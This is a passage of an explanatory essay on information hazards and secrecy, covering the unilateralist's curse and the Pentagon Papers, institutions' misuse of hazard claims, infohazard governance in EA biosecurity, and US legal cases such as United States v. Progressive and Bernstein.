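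The most serious objection to deferring to the group is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral acts more readily when they turned out well than when they turned out badly, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that where institutions already discourage dissent, telling people to conform could make matters worse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* remarks that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting.

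### Reasons that outsiders can't check

Officials, companies and laboratories can all misuse the word "hazard" in this way. A company that has left a flaw open for a year can say that discussing it would help hackers, and a laboratory that has had an accident can say that the details would help terrorists. Either might be telling the truth, but outsiders can't check because the evidence is also kept secret.

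Crawford and colleagues complain that calling something an "info hazard" shuts down discussion "by fiat", since the person who says it can claim that the reasons are hazardous too. They add that lawmakers, ethics boards and the police can't step in if they never hear about a problem. Williams-Jones warns that institutions can use dual use as a shortcut to broad restrictions, which in practice "protects institutions more than researchers or the public".

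Secrecy can give a few people a lot of influence even if they mean well. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* describes this among biosecurity researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. According to the post, whose author had a scholarship from Open Philanthropy, this funder acted as gatekeeper for efforts to build the community, and its staff were too busy to explain their views on hazards to newcomers. Junior researchers therefore deferred to senior ones without knowing their reasons.

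This also made it harder to persuade anyone else. For example, some researchers wanted governments to stockpile high-quality respirators. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, and taxpayers could reasonably ask what threat justified the expense. A commenter replied that natural pandemics and laboratory accidents are enough to justify most such policies, so advocates rarely need to discuss engineered weapons. If so, someone who says a policy can be defended only with secret reasons deserves some suspicion.

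An institution that really has to keep a secret can make abuse of that secrecy less likely by letting an independent expert see the evidence, announcing that it is withholding something, and setting a date to review the decision. None of these steps gives an attacker the details.

People who live near a laboratory have a strong claim to know whether it works on dangerous viruses, whether any have escaped, who is responsible and what to do in an emergency. They have a much weaker claim to know how to make one of those viruses, because they don't need that to protect themselves or to hold the laboratory to account. The Pentagon Papers contained mostly the first kind of information, since they showed what the government had known and done.

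Sometimes a warning is hard to separate from the dangerous details, because knowing that something is possible is most of what an attacker needs. Officials who withhold even a bare warning for this reason should have to persuade an independent reviewer that it would be dangerous, since the same reason is also the most convenient excuse for hiding a mistake.

### What the law allows

An American court drew a similar distinction in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The *Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. By Bostrom and colleagues' account, its staff thought that nuclear secrecy let a small elite set policy without public scrutiny, and that ending this was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. The government relied on a law that makes information on nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even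 if a private citizen works it out. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article, finding no plausible reason the public needed the technical details for an informed debate.

The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published its article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the judge had been right.

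The *Bernstein* case concerned a defensive technology. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but American export rules treated such programs as munitions and required a licence. A federal district court ruled that the First Amendment protected the program's source code as speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, so this case also ended without a final ruling from a higher court.

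A federal statute passed in 1999 makes it a crime to teach people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that somebody use the information for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to teach a particular person while knowing that they plan to use it that way. A scientist who publishes for other scientists without that intent or knowledge isn't committing this crime, no matter how foreseeable the misuse is.

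Moral responsibility also covers careless people who meant no harm. Miller and Selgelid point out that the law need not forbid everything unethical. One good reason for legal restraint is that officials with the power to stop dangerous papers could also stop embarrassing ones. Douglas similarly argues that giving scientists the freedom to publish doesn't settle how they should use it. A journal may therefore have the legal right to print a paper that it ought to hold back. Disclosure may also be right when the law forbids it. Many people think Ellsberg was right to leak the Pentagon Papers, though the government prosecuted him for it.
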